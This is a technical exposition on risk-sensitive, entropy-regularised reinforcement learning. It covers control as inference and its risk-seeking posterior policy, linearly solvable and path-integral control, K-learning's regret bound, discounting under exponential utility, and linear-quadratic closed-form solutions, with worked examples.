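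| Equal penalties | βτ = 1 and no discounting | τ |
| No chance | deterministic transitions, and a two-step or log-probability objective | τ, since β has no effect |
| Shared channel | control and noise push the system in the same directions, and control is cheap where noise is large | one number λ for the values, though the policy also depends on the cost of control |
| K-learning | the designer sets β = 1/τ and applies β to model uncertainty | τ |

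### A linear Bellman equation

With z(s) = exp(V(s)/τ) and no discounting, the two-step backup is

z(s) = Σₐ ρ(a|s) exp(r(s,a)/τ) · (E[z(s′)^(βτ)])^(1/(βτ))

At βτ = 1 both exponents equal 1, which leaves

z(s) = Σₐ ρ(a|s) exp(r(s,a)/τ) Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) z(s′)

This equation is linear in z, so a planner can solve it with ordinary linear algebra. (A discount factor would turn z(s′) into z(s′)^γ and destroy the linearity.) Substituting the equation into itself until the episode ends gives

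V(s) = τ log E[exp(return/τ)]

where the expectation is over episodes in which the agent simply follows the reference policy ρ. The planner can therefore estimate the optimal value by simulating the agent's habit, without searching for a better policy.

The simulation may need many runs when τ is small. Suppose an agent makes ten choices between two actions, and only one of the 1,024 possible sequences earns a reward of 1. With τ = 0.05 and a uniform reference, V is 0.65. A planner that simulates 500 episodes has a 61% chance of never sampling the rewarded sequence, in which case it would estimate V at 0.

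### The posterior policy and its optimism

The policy that goes with the linear equation is

π(a|s) ∝ ρ(a|s) exp(r(s,a)/τ) E[z(s′)]

Control as inference shifts the rewards so that each is zero or negative, then labels each step "optimal" with probability exp(r/τ). z(s) is the probability that all the remaining steps receive this label when the agent follows ρ. By Bayes' rule, π(a|s) is the probability that the agent took action a, given that all the remaining steps received the label.

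Ito and Kashima, who build on Levine's 2018 tutorial on control as inference, call this the optimal posterior. They point out that nobody had identified the objective it optimises when transitions are random. Their Corollary 4 shows that the optimal policy of the log-probability objective converges to the optimal posterior as η approaches −1, which corresponds to βτ approaching 1. β is then positive, so the posterior policy is risk-seeking.

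For example, suppose a safe action gives a reward of 1, while a gamble gives 2.4 with probability 20% and 0 otherwise, for a mean of 0.48. With τ = 0.5 and a uniform reference, a risk-neutral agent gambles 26% of the time. The posterior policy, which has β = 2, gambles 77% of the time. It chooses the gamble more often than the safe action whenever the chance of winning is above about 5%, although the gamble's mean exceeds 1 only when that chance is above 42%.

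The optimism comes from conditioning on success. If the agent gambled and everything went well, it probably won, so the conditional distribution gives the gamble a 97% chance of winning. The agent picks its actions from this distribution, but the gamble actually wins only 20% of the time. The agent's actual average reward is 0.60, compared with 0.86 for the risk-neutral agent.

The identity for the log of an average exponential gives the same result in terms of penalties. At βτ = 1, the penalty per nat is the same for departing from the reference policy as for departing from the true transition probabilities, so the agent plans as if it could make favorable transitions more likely in the same way as favorable actions. This control over transitions is only partial, because large shifts in probability incur large penalties and impossible outcomes stay impossible.

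Control as inference usually avoids this optimism by minimising relative entropy with the transition probabilities held fixed, which gives β = 0.

### Why the policy is only a limit under the log-probability objective

The tie between policies at βτ = 1 stops the log-probability objective from selecting the posterior policy, and it holds for whole episodes as well as single decisions. For an episode, the average inside the logarithm is

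E_π[exp(return/τ) · Π_t ρ(a_t|s_t)/π(a_t|s_t)]

The product of ratios corrects for how much more or less often π takes each sequence of actions than ρ does. This correction is called importance sampling. The factors of π cancel, leaving E_ρ[exp(return/τ)], which doesn't depend on π. Every policy that gives positive probability to all the actions ρ uses is therefore optimal.

The tie also affects learning when βτ is close to 1. The policy gradient in Ito and Kashima contains a factor of 1 + η, or 1 − βτ in reward notation. This factor is 0.01 at βτ = 0.99, and the gradient is zero everywhere at βτ = 1. As βτ approaches 1 from below, the unique best policy approaches the posterior policy. The two-step objective still has a unique best policy at βτ = 1, which is the posterior policy.

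### Deterministic transitions

If every action leads to one known next state, the backup becomes

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s′)

and β disappears, as Bhole and colleagues found for the two-step objective. Under the log-probability objective this needs an explanation, since the agent still draws its actions at random and β applies to that randomness too. Ito and Kashima stress this point in their Theorem 3, which states that the ordinary maximum-entropy policy is optimal for every η above −1 when the dynamics are deterministic.

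The bonus that makes up for a bad draw in a single decision does the same over a whole trajectory. For the Gibbs policy,

τ log [π(a|s)/ρ(a|s)] = r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s)

Adding this up along a trajectory makes the intermediate values cancel, so

return − τ Σ_t log [π(a_t|s_t)/ρ(a_t|s_t)] = V(s₀)

whichever actions the agent draws, so β has nothing to act on.

Suppose the agent can go right, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, or go left, where it chooses again between rewards of 2 and 0. The table below shows the three trajectories for τ = 1 and a uniform reference. The fourth column is the return minus the log-ratio of each action the agent draws. The last column is the return minus the relative entropy (the average log-ratio) in each state the agent visits.

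| Trajectory | Probability | Reward | Reward minus log-ratios | Reward minus relative entropies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then 2 | 53% | 2 | 1.24 | 1.65 |
| Left, then 0 | 7% | 0 | 1.24 | −0.35 |
| Right | 39% | 1 | 1.24 | 0.98 |

The result fails when Shannon entropy is inside the exponent because the total then varies with the draw, as the last column shows. Both versions average 1.24, but at β = −1 the certainty equivalent of the last column is 1.04. The risk-averse agent can then improve on the Gibbs policy by choosing 0 less often after going left.

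Deterministic transitions also make the equation for z linear at every β, because a power mean of a single number is that number. The posterior policy and the maximum-entropy policy are then the same. According to Ito and Kashima, no one seems to have stated this linearity explicitly before, even for ordinary maximum-entropy control.

β can matter even when transitions are nearly deterministic. At β = −1, a 1% chance of a slip that loses 1 lowers an action's value by 0.017, close to the average loss of 0.010. If the slip loses 10, the value falls by 5.4, although the average loss is only 0.1.

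### Control and noise in the same channel

In the third situation chance remains, and it acts on the system in the same way as the agent does. A gust of wind and a boat's motor, for example, can both push the boat sideways. In continuous time, let the position x follow

dx = b(x)dt + u dt + √ν dW

where b is the drift without control, u is the control, W is Brownian motion (the continuous-time version of a random walk) and ν is the variance of the noise per unit of time. The cost per unit of time is q(x) + ½Ru², and there may be a final cost. The agent minimises (1/θ) log E[exp(θ · cost)], where θ = −β, so a positive θ is risk-averse.

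The agent doesn't randomise u, but its control still has an action temperature τ. Control shifts the distribution of the noise, so the relative entropy between controlled and uncontrolled paths grows at rate u²/(2ν). The control cost ½Ru² is νR times this rate, so τ = νR.

Let J(x,t) be the optimal remaining cost, with subscripts for derivatives. The Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, the continuous-time counterpart of the Bellman backup, is

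0 = min over u of { J_t + (b + u)J_x + ½νJ_xx + q + ½Ru² + ½θνJ_x² }

The last term is the penalty for risk, since the noise gives J a variance of νJ_x² per unit of time. The best control is u = −J_x/R. Substituting it gives

0 = J_t + bJ_x + ½νJ_xx + q − ½(1/R − θν)J_x²

Only the squared term is nonlinear. To remove it, write J = −λ log Z. Then

½νJ_xx = −½νλ Z_xx/Z + (ν/2λ)J_x²

and the two squared terms cancel if ν/λ = 1/R − θν, or

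1/λ = 1/(νR) − θ

What remains is a linear equation for Z:

Z_t + bZ_x + ½νZ_xx = qZ/λ

Its solution is an average over uncontrolled paths, Z = E₀[exp(−C/λ)], where C contains the state costs and the final cost. Van den Broek, Wiegerinck and Kappen (2012) derive this result in *Risk Sensitive Path Integral Control*, which extends Kappen's 2005 method from risk-neutral to risk-sensitive agents. If θ = 1/(νR), then 1/λ is zero and the equation is already linear in J, which equals the average of C without control.

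The formula for λ means that the optimal cost for an agent with risk aversion θ equals the certainty equivalent of doing nothing for an agent with risk aversion θ − 1/(νR). Control therefore lowers the cost by as much as reducing risk aversion by 1/(νR) would.

For example, let νR = 1, and suppose the system ends in a certain region 10% of the time without control. The region is either a threat, with a final cost of 10, or a target, with a final cost of −10. Everything else has zero cost.

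| θ | 1/λ | Optimal cost with a threat | Optimal cost with a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 0.05 | −8.85 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.11 | −7.70 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 2 | −1 | 7.70 | −0.11 |

The risk-neutral agent expects to avoid the threat with little effort and to reach the target most of the time. The agent with θ = 2 expects almost nothing from the target. Van den Broek and colleagues find the same contrast in the controls. Agents with a positive λ steer strongly towards targets and hardly react to threats, whereas agents with a negative λ do the reverse.

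### What λ leaves undetermined

For a given noise level, λ determines the optimal cost J but not the control, because u = −J_x/R also depends on R. When ν = 1, an agent with R = 1 and θ = 0 and an agent with R = ½ and θ = 1 both have λ = 1. They have the same J, but the second agent applies twice as much force. It plans pessimistically for the noise to oppose it with half that force, so the net force in its plan is the same as the first agent's.

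Van den Broek and colleagues give an example in which the risk parameter changes how strongly the agent steers without changing when it commits to a target. Two small, valuable targets lie at −1 and +1. With a lot of time left, the best control is to steer towards the middle and let the noise help determine the target. Once the remaining time falls below 1/ν, the agent commits to the nearer one. The time of this switch doesn't depend on θ, provided that the targets are valuable enough relative to λ.

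They also simulated a target next to a threat, with 1,000 runs for each of four values of θ between −1 and 3. As θ rose, the most common total cost went up, but very high costs became rarer. An agent with θ near minus infinity expects the noise to take it along the best possible path without any control, and one with θ near plus infinity expects the worst path whatever it does. If the limiting cost is finite, neither agent exerts any control.

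With more than one dimension, the squared terms cancel only if νR is the same in every direction. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* interprets this condition as requiring a smaller penalty on control where the noise is larger. This is a strong restriction. A boat that burns more fuel going sideways than forwards satisfies it only if the sideways noise is weaker in the same proportion, and the condition fails if noise pushes the boat in a direction it can't steer. When the condition fails, R and θ no longer combine into one number.

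Kataoka, Teranishi and Fujisaki (2026), in *Equivalence Between Continuous-Time Risk-Sensitive Control and Rényi Divergence Minimization*, derive the same relation by treating control as inference. They minimize the Rényi divergence, of order 1 + λθ, of the controlled paths from a target distribution that favours low-cost paths. Multiplying the resulting control by 1 + λθ gives the risk-sensitive control. This factor is 2 for the agent above with θ = 1. Their derivation requires a positive λ, so it covers all risk-seeking agents but only those risk-averse agents whose risk aversion is below 1/(νR).

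### The discrete version

In *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2012), the agent directly chooses the distribution p of the next state. It incurs a cost when p differs from the passive dynamics P₀, which describe what happens without control. In the risk-neutral case, this cost is the relative entropy KL(p‖P₀). The equation for z is linear even though β = 0, because picking an action and drawing the next state are the same event.

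With a risk-averse θ, an ordinary relative-entropy cost no longer gives a linear equation. Dvijotham and Todorov replace it with the Rényi divergence

(1/(θ(θ − 1))) log Σ P₀(s′)^θ p(s′)^(1−θ)

which approaches the relative entropy as θ goes to zero. With a temperature of 1 and a state cost q(s), minimising over p gives

J(s) = q(s) − (1/(1 − θ)) log E₀[exp(−(1 − θ)J(s′))]

so 1/λ = 1 − θ, in agreement with the continuous-time formula. For two Gaussians with the same variance, their Rényi divergence equals the relative entropy at every θ. Over a very short time the controlled and uncontrolled systems have just such distributions, which is why the continuous-time version can keep its usual quadratic cost.

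Linearity lets a planner combine solutions to problems that differ only in their final costs. A weighted sum of the z functions from two such problems solves a third, whose final cost is a soft minimum of the original two when θ is below 1. For example, an animator can combine controllers for reaching each of two chairs into a controller for reaching either one. In an experiment with a point mass on hilly ground, the agent with θ = 0.1 stayed on a lower, broader hill, while the one with θ = −0.1 chose a higher, steeper hill from which a small push could dislodge it.

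There are two reasons for caution about this framework. First, agents with different values of θ differ in their cost of control as well as their attitude to risk. Second, the framework assumes that an agent can choose any distribution over next states, which few real agents can do. Ito and Kashima raise this second objection and note that their own linear equation for deterministic systems doesn't need the assumption.

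### K-learning and the reason for one temperature

Being risk-seeking about its model can help an agent learn quickly, because an uncertain action might turn out to be the best. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (O'Donoghue, 2018) builds the K-learning algorithm on this idea. The algorithm applies the risk parameter β to model uncertainty, sets β = 1/τ, and follows the Gibbs policy at temperature τ.

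Suppose the agent chooses among several actions with uncertain values Q_a. Define the certainty equivalent of each as C_a = τ log E[exp(Q_a/τ)], where the average is over the agent's beliefs. The aim is to bound the expected value of the best action:

E[maxₐ Q_a] ≤ τ log E[maxₐ exp(Q_a/τ)] ≤ τ log Σₐ exp(C_a/τ)

The first inequality holds because a risk-seeking agent values a gamble at no less than its mean. The second holds because the largest of several positive numbers is at most their sum. The right-hand side is a soft maximum whose temperature comes from the exponential utility, so choosing β also fixes the temperature at 1/β.

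The Gibbs policy attains this soft maximum when the objective includes an entropy bonus. Subtracting the reward the agent actually expects therefore gives a bound on its regret, the shortfall from the best action:

expected regret ≤ Σₐ π(a)(C_a − E[Q_a]) + τH(π)

The first term is the agent's optimism, and the second is its randomness. For Gaussian beliefs with variance σ_a², the optimism about an action is σ_a²/(2τ). A low temperature τ makes the agent too optimistic and a high one makes it too random, so this one parameter has to balance the two.

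Suppose the agent believes that action A has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and that action B has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The better of the two is worth 0.68 on average.

| τ | C for A | C for B | Probability of B | Upper bound on the best value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.70 | 1.40 | almost 100% | 1.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 62% | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 49% | 1.27 |

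The bound is tightest near τ = 0.2. At that temperature, a Gibbs policy without the optimism would choose B only 38% of the time.

### The regret bound

For problems with several steps, the exact certainty equivalents are hard to compute. K-learning instead uses upper bounds on them, the K-values. At step l of an episode with L steps, they satisfy

K(s,a) = E[r(s,a)] + (σ² + (L − l)²)/(2τn) + Σ_s′ E[P(s′|s,a)] · τ log Σ_a′ exp(K(s′,a′)/τ)

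Here σ measures the noise in the rewards, and n is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s at this step (or 1 if it never has). The second term is a bonus for uncertainty about both the rewards and the transitions. The third takes a plain average over next states, so the agent is risk-neutral about chance. Setting βτ = 1 therefore doesn't make this equation linear, although it does when β applies to chance.

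In the published version, O'Donoghue proves that the total regret after T steps, averaged over the agent's prior, is at most

2√((σ² + L²) · L · S · A · T · log A · (1 + log(T/L)))

with S states and A actions. Apart from the logarithms, the bound grows with the square root of T, so learning for 100 times as long cuts the bound on average regret per step to about a tenth. It is within a factor of √L of the best that any algorithm can guarantee, again ignoring logarithms. The theorem assumes average rewards between 0 and 1, independent priors and a particular family of priors (Dirichlet) for the transitions. The agent must also know the prior, although O'Donoghue notes that a wrong prior still gives regret that grows more slowly than T, as long as it doesn't rule out the truth.

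K-learning lowers the temperature over time so its guarantee holds however long the agent learns. If the number of episodes is known in advance, a suitable fixed temperature gives essentially the same bound. For a choice between two actions with σ = 1, the schedule in O'Donoghue starts at τ = 0.85 and falls to 0.20 by round 100 and 0.03 by round 10,000. Since β = 1/τ, the agent becomes more risk-seeking as it becomes less random. After t rounds, the bonus for an action the agent has taken n times is roughly proportional to √t/n, so it shrinks for actions the agent keeps taking and grows for those it stops taking. The agent can also choose τ before each episode by minimising the upper bound. This is a convex problem, and choosing τ this way tended to work better in the experiments.

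*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue) shows what can happen without the optimism. An agent starts at one end of a chain of states and can either move right, for a tiny negative reward, or leave. The reward in the last state is either always 1 or always −1, with equal probability, and the agent can only find out which by going there. An entropy-regularised agent that plans with the average reward of zero moves right about half the time in each state. On a chain of 20 states, it would need about half a million episodes to reach the end.

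"Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right" criticizes the usual version of control as inference because its "posterior" comes from exponentiated rewards and ignores what the agent doesn't know about its environment. The paper's own method, VAPOR, reaches the end in the first episode. It gives each state-action pair its own temperature, which still controls both optimism and entropy. If the agent's uncertainty about a reward has standard deviation σ and its plan visits that state and action with probability λ, the best temperature is σ/√(−2 log λ). VAPOR's entropy measures the spread of the states and actions the agent visits, not just of its choices within each state.

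If the parameters are tied by β = 1/τ, the agent can't be cautious about its model, and it can't become less random without becoming more risk-seeking. This suits an agent that has many episodes to learn from, but not one that must avoid a disaster in its first episode.

### Same formula, different averages

Two objectives can contain the same log of an average exponential, with the same parameter value, and still describe different problems. With k = 1, the formula gave 1.43 for a choice between actions worth 2 and 0, and also for a bet on a fair coin that pays 2 or 0. It gives the same value for an agent that applies β = 1 to its uncertainty about the model and plays a machine that either always pays 2 or always pays 0, if the agent considers both equally likely. The agent expects to earn 1 on the first play. After that play it knows which amount the machine pays, whereas more data about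 the coin doesn't change how the agent values the next bet.

Setting βτ = 1 in the planner of Grau-Moya and colleagues doesn't merge these averages either. The exponent 1/(βτ) disappears from their recursion, which becomes

V(s) = τ log Σₐ ρ(a|s) E_μ[exp(Q_θ(s,a)/τ)]

The averages over actions and over models now appear together with the same weight. But Q_θ still contains a plain average over next states inside the exponential, so the equation isn't linear in z. As data accumulates and the belief μ narrows to a single model, the average over models drops out, but the agent still chooses its actions at random with temperature τ.

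## Discounting and the fading of the risk parameter

The linear backup at βτ = 1 works only without discounting. A discount factor also affects risk at every other value of βτ, because it shrinks later rewards and an agent with exponential utility responds differently to the same gamble when the stakes are smaller.

The static criterion applies the certainty equivalent once, to the whole discounted return:

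(1/β) log E[exp(β(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …))]

At step t, the rewards already collected are a constant and drop out of the comparison between actions. What remains is γᵗG_t, where G_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + … is the return counted from step t. The agent therefore ranks its options by E[exp(βγᵗG_t)], exactly as a new agent would if it started at step t with the risk parameter

β_t = βγᵗ

The action temperature doesn't fade in this way, provided that the objective discounts the penalty for departing from the reference policy at the same rate as the reward. At step t both carry the factor γᵗ, which cancels when the agent weighs one against the other. The backup becomes

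Q_t(s,a) = r(s,a) + (γ/β_{t+1}) log E[exp(β_{t+1}V_{t+1}(s′))]

where V_{t+1} is the soft value computed from Q_{t+1}.

*Beyond Expectation* proves this equation for a fixed policy without an entropy term, and credits the schedule βγᵗ to Hau and colleagues.

The product of the two parameters is now βτγᵗ. At γ = 0.99 it halves about every 69 steps, so the agent gradually approaches risk-neutral soft control. Suppose that at every step the agent faces the earlier choice between a sure 1 and an even chance of 2.4 or nothing, with β = −1, τ = 0.5 and a uniform reference.

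| Step | β_t | β_tτ | Value of the gamble | Probability of gambling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.61 | 31% |
| 69 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0.86 | 43% |
| 138 | −0.25 | −0.125 | 1.02 | 51% |
| 276 | −0.06 | −0.03 | 1.16 | 58% |

The probability approaches 60%, the risk-neutral figure, although neither the choice nor the agent's stated β has changed.

For a risk-seeking agent, βτγᵗ can equal 1 at one step at most. If βτ = 2, this happens around step 69, and if βτ is below 1, it never happens. The posterior policy of control as inference is optimal only if the product is 1 at every step, so no fixed β and τ make it optimal in a discounted problem of this kind.

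Leaving the policy penalty undiscounted would keep the product of the risk parameter and the temperature constant, but only because the temperature, measured in the rewards of step t, would grow as τ/γᵗ. The agent would therefore respond less and less to rewards and end up following the reference policy. At βτ = 1, the optimal value would again be τ log E[exp(return/τ)] under the reference policy, now with the discounted return.

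### Infinitely many risk levels

A risk-neutral planner solves one equation in which V appears on both sides. Under the static criterion, the value at β depends on the value at βγ, which depends on the value at βγ², and so on. So finding the optimal value at one risk level requires the optimal values at infinitely many, as Thoppe, Naskar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility*. The best policy may also change from step to step, even though the problem stays the same.

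In *Policy Stability and Ultimate Stationarity in Discounted Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Control*, Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2026) prove that for every discount factor, a single stationary policy (one that uses the same rule at every step) is optimal for all risk parameters of a given sign that are close enough to zero. Since βγᵗ eventually gets that close, some optimal policy becomes stationary after finitely many steps. Thoppe and colleagues credit this result to Jaquette (1976). Bäuerle and colleagues offer a new proof because they found several steps of the original hard to verify.

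Their theorem applies to agents without an entropy term. In the repeated choice, such an agent takes the safe option until step 126, when β_t rises past the breakpoint at −0.28, and takes the gamble from then on. With a positive temperature, the policy never becomes exactly stationary, because the Gibbs probabilities respond to every small change in β_t.

In practice a planner can stop after finitely many levels. Bäuerle and colleagues run the recursion once from the lowest conceivable return and once from the highest, so the true value lies between the two results. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, 917 levels bring the results within 0.01 of each other. In *Approximate Solution of Infinite-horizon Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, Zhang, Sinha and colleagues derive explicit stopping rules, and the number of iterations grows only with the logarithm of the desired precision.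 They note that their backup isn't a contraction. This is because they store average exponentials; in units of reward, each backup shrinks errors by a factor of γ.

Another shortcut is to treat the agent as risk-neutral after step k. Thoppe and colleagues object that this ignores the risk aversion that remains at step k, but that omission quickly matters less as k grows, because the resulting error in the value is at most |β|γ²ᵏ/8 times the squared range of the return. For β = −1 in the same problem, k = 584 is enough for a precision of 0.01.

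### Keeping the risk parameter fixed

The nested criterion avoids the whole grid by using the same β at every step:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + (γ/β) log E[exp(βV(s′))]

with V(s) again the soft value. As in the planner of Grau-Moya and colleagues, each backup reduces the largest error by at least a factor of γ, so there is one solution, and it comes with a stationary policy.

Thoppe and colleagues trace this idea to Porteus (1975), who required consistency between stages and so kept the risk parameter constant. Porteus's equation has the discount factor inside the exponential:

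Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + (1/β) log E[exp(βγV(s′))]

The two versions look like different criteria, but multiplying and dividing by γ gives

(1/β) log E[exp(βγV′)] = γ · (1/(βγ)) log E[exp(βγV′)]

The right-hand side is the first version with βγ in place of β, so Porteus's agent is slightly closer to risk-neutral at the same β. If the next state is worth 2 or 0 with equal probability, then at γ = 0.9 and β = −1 the future is worth 0.51 with γ outside and 0.54 with γ inside. The outside version also gives 0.54 if β is replaced by βγ = −0.9. At γ = 0.99, β and βγ differ by 1%.

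The static recursion can be written either way without changing its value, since β_tγ = β_{t+1}. The placement of γ matters only when one freezes the parameter, because the two versions freeze it at different points on the schedule.

The imagined opponent also helps explain the effect of freezing the risk parameter. Under the static criterion, the opponent incurs a penalty of 1/|β| per nat for shifting the probabilities at any step, measured in rewards at step 0, while the harm it can do shrinks with γᵗ. Eventually the harm is too small to justify the penalty. The nested criterion discounts the penalty as well, so the opponent stays equally strong at every step.

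### How far apart the two criteria are

Since βγᵗ is closer to zero than β at every later step, a risk-averse agent's nested value for a fixed policy is never above its static value. For a risk-seeking agent, the order reverses. The two values are equal when both the transitions and the policy are deterministic.

In the earlier repeated choice at β = −1 and γ = 0.99, but now without an entropy term, always playing safe is worth 100. Always gambling is worth 120 on average, but 87 under the static criterion and 61 under the nested one. The best plan under the static criterion switches to the gamble at step 126 and is worth about 103. An agent that optimises the nested criterion always plays safe, so its static value is about 3 below the best.

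*Beyond Expectation* bounds the gap for a fixed policy by

|β|γD² / (8(1 − γ²))

where D is the difference between the highest and lowest nested state values. Treating the two outcomes of the gamble as states gives D = 2.4 and a bound of 36, against an actual gap of 27. If only the range of the rewards is known, the bound can be useless. For rewards between 0 and 1 and the same β and γ, it is about 62,000, although the return itself can't exceed 100.

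When β is small and each step adds an independent reward with variance v, the variance of the discounted return is v/(1 − γ²), and the risk penalty under the static criterion is |β|/2 times that variance. Under the nested criterion, the penalty is |β|/2 times v/(1 − γ), which is larger by a factor of 1 + γ, or almost 2 at γ = 0.99. Halving β in the nested criterion would roughly match the total penalties, but the agent would then take too much risk early on and too little later.

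The criteria can also rank stationary policies differently. In a counterexample by Thoppe and colleagues, action a gives no reward now and then a reward of 4 or 0 with equal probability at the next step. Action b gives 0.5 now and then 4 with probability one quarter, otherwise 0. The agent then faces the same choice again. At β = −1, always choosing b is better under Porteus's nested criterion at every discount factor, but always choosing a is better under the static criterion once γ is close enough to 1. At γ = 0.99, the nested values are about 34 for a and 39 for b, and the static values are about 60 for a and 52 for b. Under the static criterion, b's lower risk outweighs a's higher mean only for about the first 30 steps.

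Thoppe and colleagues also identify a class of problems in which the gap disappears as γ approaches 1. If rewards are never negative and every stationary policy eventually reaches a state where rewards stop, the optimal average exponentials under the two criteria differ by at most K(1 − γ), where K bounds the expected number of remaining steps. When γ is close to 1, such an episode ends before the risk parameter fades much.

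### An approximation that ignores the fading

Enders and colleagues start from the static criterion but arrive at a Bellman equation with a constant β. The step that makes this possible is the approximation

E[Xᵞ] ≈ (E[X])ᵞ

for γ close to one. In their derivation X is exp(βG), where G is the future return including entropy. Taking logarithms and dividing by βγ turns the approximation into

(1/(βγ)) log E[exp(βγG)] ≈ (1/β) log E[exp(βG)]

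It replaces the risk parameter βγ with β. The error in one step is small at γ = 0.99, but the recursion repeats the replacement at every step, so by step 69 the agent uses twice the risk parameter that the original objective prescribes. The resulting equation is exact for a nested criterion with Porteus's placement of γ.

Moving γ closer to one improves the approximation at each step but increases the number of steps that matter. In the repeated gamble, the static value is about 1.44 times the nested value at both γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.999. Short episodes make the approximation good. Over 10 steps at γ = 0.99, the static risk parameter falls by only 10%.

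A risk-averse agent trained on the approximate equation is more cautious than its stated objective requires, because the power function with exponent γ is concave and so E[Xᵞ] is at most (E[X])ᵞ. Thoppe and colleagues use this inequality to prove that the nested value is a pessimistic bound on the static value when β is negative.

### Choosing between the criteria

The argument for the static criterion is that it measures what the designer specified. If the rewards are money and γ reflects an interest rate, a loss 69 steps away is half as large in present value, so there is no reason to fear it as much as the same loss today.

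The nested criterion also depends on when the agent learns an outcome, even if it can't act on the information. Suppose a coin flip determines whether the agent receives 2.4 or nothing at step 69. At β = −1 and γ = 0.99, the nested value is 0.43 if the agent sees the result at step 1, but 0.30 if it sees the result only at step 69. The discounted return has the same distribution in both cases, so the static value is 0.43 in both.

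The nested agent, however, stays consistent over time without tracking how many steps have passed. A static agent follows its own plan as long as it keeps track of how far β has faded. But if someone restarts it or it replans with the original β, it returns to its initial caution. In the repeated choice, a static agent that replans from scratch at every step would always intend to gamble 126 steps later and never do so.

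Fading can also be undesirable in itself. In an example from Thoppe and colleagues, a safe action gives no reward, while a risky one gives a reward of 1 but has a 1% chance of leading to a permanent loss of 10 per step. With γ = 0.9, a risk-neutral agent takes the risk. A nested agent with β = −0.1 values the risky action at about −48 and never takes it. A static agent with the same β also refuses at first, but starts taking the risk after about 37 steps. By then, discounting makes a disaster count for only 2% as much as one at the start, even though it would be just as harmful to the people living with the agent at that time.

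The nested criterion is also more tractable. A single table of values works for every step, and Thoppe and colleagues give two versions of Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method, that provably converge to its solution. But *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* proves that, in the worst case, the data needed to learn a good policy from a fixed dataset grow exponentially with |β|/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 and |β| = 0.1, the exponential factor is about 22,000.

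Sometimes γ stands for neither interest nor impatience but for the chance that the episode continues. Then it belongs in the transition probabilities, and the future contributes

(1/β) log(1 − γ + γE[exp(βV(s′))])

This is exact for the undiscounted return, β stays constant, and the backup is again linear at βτ = 1. However, the agent now also faces risk from the episode's uncertain length, which can outweigh everything else. For example, if the agent receives a reward of −1 per step until the episode ends and γ = 0.99, any β below about −0.01 makes the value minus infinity.

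## Closed-form solutions for linear systems and continuous time

The effect of τ and β on a policy usually has to be computed numerically, but an exact formula exists when the next state is a linear function of the current state and the action, plus Gaussian noise, and the cost is quadratic. Engineers use such models for systems that should stay near a set point, such as a hovering drone. Because the agent minimises costs, the formulas are simpler when written with η = −β, where a positive η means risk aversion. Costs are not discounted.

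### A single step

Suppose a system moves from state x to

x′ = x + u + w

where u is the agent's action and w is Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance σ². The cost is (u² + x′²)/2, so the agent wants to bring the state close to zero without pushing too hard. The certainty equivalent of the cost of missing zero is

(1/η) log E[exp(ηx′²/2)] = (x + u)²/(2(1 − ησ²)) − (1/(2η)) log(1 − ησ²)

Risk aversion therefore multiplies the cost of a miss by 1/(1 − ησ²). The last term is the same for every action. Adding u²/2 gives a Q-value that is a parabola in u, and the Gibbs policy, proportional to exp(−Q/τ), is a Gaussian with

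mean −x/(2 − ησ²) and variance τ(1 − ησ²)/(2 − ησ²)

The table gives the results for σ² = 1. The gain is the fraction of x that the average action cancels.

| | η = −2 | η = 0 | η = 0.5 | η = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Variance of the action | 0.75τ | 0.50τ | 0.33τ | 0.09τ |

Risk aversion changes both the mean and the spread of the actions. When deviations are penalized more heavily, the agent corrects the state more strongly and varies its actions less. The temperature changes only the spread, because the loss is quadratic in the action and therefore symmetric around its minimum.

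An observer who knows the costs and σ² can therefore recover both parameters from the agent's actions. For example, if σ² = 1, the gain is 0.67 and the variance is 0.1, then η = 0.5 and τ = 0.3.

### Several steps

Ito and Kashima solve the general problem, in which x and u are vectors and

x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t

The noise has covariance Σ, each step costs ½(xᵀMx + uᵀRu), and the final state costs ½xᵀM_T x. They state the policy for a temperature of 1, but their proof for a general temperature shows where τ belongs:

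u ~ N(−S⁻¹BᵀΠ̃Ax, τS⁻¹)

with S = R + BᵀΠ̃B and Π̃ = Π_{t+1}(I − ηΣΠ_{t+1})⁻¹. The matrix Π_t gives the cost of being in state x at step t, which is ½xᵀΠ_t x plus a constant. It comes from a backward recursion that starts at Π_T = M_T:

Π_t = M + AᵀΠ̃A − AᵀΠ̃BS⁻¹BᵀΠ̃A

The recursion doesn't contain τ. Ito and Kashima point out that the mean action is therefore the control that a risk-sensitive agent without an entropy term would choose, which isn't true in general. In the earlier two-step problem, a higher temperature created risk because acting imprecisely was harmful in one state and harmless in the other. Here, drawing the action at random raises the Q-value by an average of τ/2 per dimension of u in every state, so the temperature doesn't make any state more or less attractive.

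The Rényi objective leads to the same policy, provided that ητ is below 1. Above that, the integral that defines its state value diverges.

### Where the solution breaks down

The single-step formula requires ησ² < 1. The probability density of a large disturbance w falls like exp(−w²/(2σ²)), while the exponential of its cost grows like exp(ηw²/2). When ησ² reaches 1, the growth cancels the fall, and the average is infinite whatever the agent does. All actions are then equally bad under the objective. The mean-variance approximation does not show this failure, because the mean and variance of the cost are finite at every η.

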